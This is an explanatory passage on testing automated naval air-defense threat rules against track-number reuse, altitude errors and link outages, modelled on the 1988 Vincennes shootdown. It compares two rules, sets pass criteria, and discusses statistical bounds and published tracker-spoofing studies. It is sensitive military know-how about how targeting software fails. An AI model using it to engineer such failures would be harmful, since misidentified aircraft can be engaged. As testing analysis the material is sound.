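The test uses the track numbers from 1988. Ship A replaces its own number, 4474, with ship B's 4131, and the third unit later assigns 4474 to the jet. Testers inject these changes through link messages and create the outage by withholding every message for 28 seconds.

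The two altitude faults change the altitude that the consoles and threat rules receive. The test switches to a source that reads lower, the opposite of the 1988 switch, because only a drop in reported altitude can look like a descent.

Fogarty's team suspected that a petty officer had confused range with altitude when speaking. The software equivalent is a message with the range in its altitude field. The test starts this fault at 356 seconds, when the airliner is 11.4 miles away at 11,580 feet, so the displayed altitude barely changes. If the fault started at 300 seconds, the displayed altitude would jump from 9,900 to 17,000 feet, which a simple check could catch.

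### Two threat rules

Both rules use the simple engagement rule from the first section, with limits of 20 miles for range, 300 knots for speed, and a descent of more than 500 feet per minute over the last 20 seconds. Neither advises engaging an aircraft marked as a friend. Published simulations use similar rules. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019), for example, describes simulated air-defense operators who judge threats by range, altitude, speed and type.

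The two rules differ in how they find the aircraft's data:

```
number_rule:
    save the track number when the aircraft first looks suspicious
    get speed and altitude by looking up the saved number
    if the number returns nothing, keep the last values

object_rule:
    give the aircraft a private label and follow it by position
    get speed and altitude from the track at that position
    if an old number now belongs to a track elsewhere, warn
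    if only one altitude source shows a descent, ask for confirmation
```

The number rule still takes the aircraft's range from ship A's radar, and it keeps the "assumed enemy" label it assigned when it first flagged the aircraft. This split could arise if one program watches the area around the ship and another answers queries about individual tracks. People can make the same mistake. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* reports that Navy research after the Vincennes shootdown found that operators forgot and confused track numbers.

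The object rule has a precedent in small drones. *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (2022) describes an algorithm that compares every radar track with a drone's own GPS track and picks the one with the most recent detections close to it. If the radar drops the drone's track number or swaps it with another, the algorithm finds the current number. This works because the drone reports its own position. The same check would work for an airliner broadcasting over ADS-B but not for an attacker, so the object rule has to rely on radar alone.

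### Where the number rule goes wrong

Suppose that both number faults occur and the others are off.

| Time | The airliner | What a lookup of 4474 returns | What the number rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 s | 43.8 miles, 1,860 ft, climbing | The airliner | Saves 4474 |
| 60 s | 41 miles, 2,700 ft, climbing | Nothing | Keeps its last values, which show a climb |
| 240 s | 23 miles, 8,100 ft, climbing | The jet at 12,000 ft | Takes the jet's data for the airliner's |
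| 272 s | 19.8 miles, 9,060 ft, climbing | The jet at 10,720 ft, descending | Advises engaging the airliner |

The number rule first goes wrong at 60 seconds, when it keeps using a number that no longer refers to any aircraft. The error does no harm until 272 seconds, when the airliner comes within 20 miles and the rule counts the jet's descent as the airliner's. The airliner itself has climbed 600 feet over the previous 20 seconds.

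The object rule records 4131 as the airliner's new track number at 60 seconds. At 240 seconds it finds the number 4474 on a track 120 miles from the airliner and issues a warning. It gives no engagement advice because the airliner is climbing.

Looking up more data by track number would improve the number rule's test results without fixing the rule. If the rule also looked up the range, it would find the jet at 110 miles and stay silent. If it looked up the identity, it would find a friendly aircraft and stay silent too. Either version would pass every run with an airliner, but it would also ignore an enemy fighter flying the same route.

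A threat rule can also mistake the jump in data for jamming. In *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, a large relative change between two reports on a target indicates jamming, and the simulated command center may send an interceptor to investigate. In the worked test, the altitude under track number 4474 rises 365% without any jamming, from 2,580 feet in the last report on the airliner to 12,000 feet in the first report on the jet.

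Calculating the uncertainty of the threat would not help either. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) defines threat as a value between 0 and 1 and calculates its probability distribution from that of the target's motion data. This is useful when a radar's measurements are noisy, but a lookup of 4474 returns precise data on the jet, so the calculation would give a threat value with low uncertainty for the wrong aircraft.

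### What counts as a pass

A system has to meet three requirements.

| Requirement | How testers check it |
|---|---|
| No engagement advice uses another aircraft's data. | The simulator records which aircraft each value came from. Any advice that used a value from a different aircraft fails. |
| The system warns when a number passes to another aircraft. | The warning comes within 12 seconds of the first report under the reused number, and before any advice. |
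| The system asks for confirmation when sources conflict. | If one altitude source shows a descent and another does not, the request comes before any advice. |

The time limit matters because a detector that waits for strong evidence can warn too late. *The detection and rectification for identity-switch based on unfalsified control* (2023) tested a method on video in which a tracker moved one person's identity to another at frame 40. To avoid false alarms, the method required more than ten consecutive suspicious frames, and it reported the switch at frame 53. In the worked test, a delay of 13 updates would last 52 seconds, so the warning would come at 292 seconds, 20 seconds after the number rule had advised engaging the airliner.

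A request for confirmation also has to identify the conflict. On the Vincennes, one operator asked the system more than 20 times to assign a radar beam for guiding the missiles, according to the US Department of Defense. The system would not assign it until another operator finished the authorization sequence, and that operator pressed the wrong buttons several times. These steps delayed the launch, but the timeline shows no request from the system to check the altitude.

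In the worked test, ship A's crew could ask ship B's crew, whose radar also shows the airliner climbing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of USS Sides, the frigate near the Vincennes, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not report this because he assumed the cruiser's radar gave a better picture. The US Department of Defense report records only that he considered the aircraft no threat. In either account, he might have given his opinion if the cruiser's crew had asked him directly.

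As in the heading-offset test for Flight 752, some runs need to include a real attack. Testers can replace the airliner with a fighter that follows the same path and starts to dive at 240 seconds. If the friendly jet stays level, no descent appears under 4474, so the number rule misses the attack.

They should also count warnings and requests in runs without faults. *TrackShield* (2026), a defense for camera-based tracking software, shows how a safeguard can score well on one measure and still be useless. At its strictest setting, it deleted every new track. Identity switches fell to zero, but missed objects rose from 3,860 without the defense to 9,938.

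### Faults alone and in combination

Five faults that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. In eight of them, the track number is reused without first being dropped, so two aircraft would share it at the same time. That is a different fault, so the test leaves out those eight and keeps the other 24. The table shows nine runs without random noise, including one with a larger altitude difference.

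| Faults switched on | Number rule | Object rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | No advice | No advice |
| Number change | No advice, but its data stop at 60 s | No advice |
| Link loss | No advice | No advice |
| Altitude source, 550 ft lower | No advice | No advice |
| Altitude source, 800 ft lower | Wrong advice at 300 s | Asks at 300 s |
| Range as altitude | Wrong advice at 364 s | Asks at 364 s |
| Number change and range as altitude | No advice | Asks at 364 s |
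| Number change and reuse | Wrong advice at 272 s | Warns at 240 s |
| All five | Wrong advice at 272 s | Warns at 240 s, asks at 368 s |

One fault can hide another. When range replaces altitude, the number rule gives wrong advice eight seconds later. If the track number has already changed, the rule no longer uses the airliner's altitude, so it gives no advice. A tester who tested only the two faults together would wrongly conclude that the rule could handle a wrong altitude.

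The 28-second outage has no effect at its default time because ship A's own radar keeps following the airliner. If testers move it to 240 seconds, ship A receives word of the reuse 28 seconds late. The object rule then gives its warning at 268 seconds, and the number rule gives its wrong advice at 288. If testers move the outage to 60 seconds, the other units never receive the message to drop 4474, and the airliner may appear twice on their displays.

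Random noise changes the result for the 550-foot difference. Without noise, the airliner's climb of 600 feet in 20 seconds exceeds the drop by 50 feet, so the track still appears to climb. If each altitude reading has a random error of 100 feet, the apparent change falls below the descent limit in about 6% of comparisons. Five comparisons span the switch, so the number rule gives wrong advice in about 28% of runs. Testers therefore need many runs with different noise, even for a fault that seems harmless in a single run.

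*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) is a precedent from cyber defense for varying errors jointly. It exposed automated defenders to false alerts and missed alerts, each at five rates from 0 to 100%. It tested 15 combinations, leaving out those that were equivalent to others with the labels reversed. The three defenders, all run in the same simulated network, were a trained one, one with a fixed rule and one that acted at random.

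### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the object rule completes 300 independent runs without a single wrong engagement. The best estimate of its failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains how to find an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

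(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If 300 runs produce no wrong engagements, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut for this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of runs. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, as in a two-sided interval, which raises the limit to 1.2%. One wrong engagement in 300 runs would raise the one-sided limit to about 1.6%.

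Some published simulations overstate what a perfect score proves. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026) reports that a team of vehicles succeeded in all 100 trials, in which the threats' positions, ranges and speeds varied at random, and gives the success rate as 1.00 ± 0.000. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero whenever every trial succeeds, but by Cook's method the failure rate could be as high as 3%. The researchers had predicted a success rate of 0.978, which would produce 100 successes in a row about 11% of the time, so the result is consistent with their prediction but only weakly confirms it.

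The 1% limit also requires the runs to be independent. If the software always responds the same way to the same input, 300 replays of one scenario count as one run. The random noise and start times in the pseudocode make the runs differ, but every run uses the same route, climb rate and pair of ships.

The limit applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If each fault has a 50% chance of occurring, only a quarter of the runs include a track number that changes and is then reused. The limit for those 75 runs is about 4%. All five faults occur together in about nine runs, for which the limit is about 28%. Reaching a 1% limit for each of the 24 combinations would take 7,200 clean runs. At seven minutes per run, that is 35 days of continuous testing, which is easy for software that runs faster than real time but impractical with a crew.

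The count also restarts when the software changes. If testers find a wrong engagement in run 200 and the developers fix the cause, the 199 clean runs before it don't count toward the new version, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

### Rare faults and familiar tests

One objection to such a test is that it includes far more faults than a ship would meet in service. With each fault at 50%, the number rule gives wrong advice in at least a quarter of the runs, which says nothing about how often it would do so at sea. The answer is to report the failure rate separately for each combination and weight the rates by how often the combinations occur in service:

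overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₄r₂₄,

where r is the failure rate within a combination and w is that combination's share of real encounters. If a reused number coincides with an approaching unknown aircraft once in 100,000 encounters, and the number rule always fails in that case, this combination adds one wrong engagement per 100,000 encounters. A test with faults at their natural frequency would be almost useless for finding this out, because 300 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

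The weights are the weak point of this method because outsiders don't have the service records needed to estimate them, and even the armed forces may not have recorded every reuse of a track number. Without weights, testers can still compare two versions of the software on the same faults, but they cannot tell how safe either version is at sea.

Another objection is that a system can do well by fitting the test's particular faults. The object rule does so well partly because its two checks match the faults in the list. It would do worse if the third unit gave 4474 to an aircraft one mile from the airliner, because a rule that follows aircraft by position might not tell the two apart. Testers can try this with the size setting for the reuse fault.

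The problem is more serious for software trained on examples. In the cyber-defense experiment, the researchers trained a separate defender for each combination of error rates and tested it at those same rates. The results therefore don't show how well a defender would perform if the real rates were different.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) measured this effect in image recognition. It tested monitoring software that predicts how an image detector's errors change as the images get worse. The researchers left one type of degradation out of the monitor's training, then compared its error on that type with the error of a monitor trained on all types.

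| Degradation | Error after training on it | Error without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Fog | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Glass blur | 0.040 | 0.094 |

The monitor handled unfamiliar random noise almost as well as familiar noise, but its error on unfamiliar glass blur more than doubled. Assuming the detector's average behavior would have been more accurate for glass blur (an error of 0.056). The figures for unfamiliar degradations come from a single training run each, so the exact values may not be reliable. Air-defense testers could do something similar by telling developers about four of the five faults, keeping the fifth secret, and changing the secret fault for each new version.

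Testers should also fix the rule's settings before they inject any faults. *AegisBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the Navy's Aegis, tests software for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images. It sets each detector's confidence threshold once on clean images and keeps it in all 28 test conditions, because a deployed system cannot retune itself for each one. In the worked test, raising the descent limit from 500 to 2,500 feet per minute would let the number rule pass the default run, since the jet descends at 2,400, even though the rule would still be using the wrong aircraft's data.

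### Published experiments with degraded tracks

Few published experiments give an automated threat evaluator wrong tracks and measure its decisions. Most recent work tests either the tracking or the decisions.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a system that ranks attacking drones by threat and assigns defenders to them. The researchers changed or removed parts of the system, including ranking, risk prediction and assignment, under three sets of conditions. Under normal conditions, sensing was good enough for threat ranking and assignment to affect the outcome. Under degraded sensing, the system only occasionally had usable data on several targets at once because the detection threshold was stricter. Under the third set of conditions, the main constraint was the defenders' limited ability to maneuver.

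Separating these conditions shows which part of the system limits its performance. The researchers also measured how quickly the system made the first interception. But the degraded sensing consists of missing data, such as a drone the system cannot see, which is a different problem from wrong data, such as an airliner that appears to have a fighter jet's altitude.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) studies a setup closer to linked ships. Several units each keep their own tracks and send data to a command center, which combines it. An attacker makes one unit report nonexistent objects in the first case, makes two units do so in the second, and makes one unit hide real objects in the third. The false tracks enter the combined picture when the command center has no measure of trust in each unit, but such a measure lets it detect the compromised unit. This method suits a unit that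 is often wrong, but the third unit in the worked test reports the jet's position accurately, so nothing would lower a trust score based on positions.

*SpoofTrackBench* (2025) tests methods for assigning radar detections to tracks, including one based on a neural network, by adding drifting, ghost and mirrored detections to simulated radar data. Two standard methods, one that finds the best overall match and one that weighs several possible matches, work well under normal conditions but are vulnerable to these false inputs. The result supports testing trackers with deliberate faults, although the paper simulates a hostile spoofer rather than ordinary data-link errors.

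The clearest numbers come from *TrackShield*, which used an existing attack to flood a camera tracker with phantom detections over 400 video frames. The tracker's identity score, which measures out of 100 how consistently it keeps the same label on the same object, fell from 56.83 to 1.12. False outputs rose from 1,175 to 189,508, and identity switches rose from 89 to 752.

These numbers cannot predict how a radar tracker would perform, because camera trackers identify objects partly by appearance and the attack was extreme. They also cover only the tracker. Testers could extend such experiments to threat evaluation by saving the faulty tracks, running both threat rules on them, and scoring the results against the true positions and identities.
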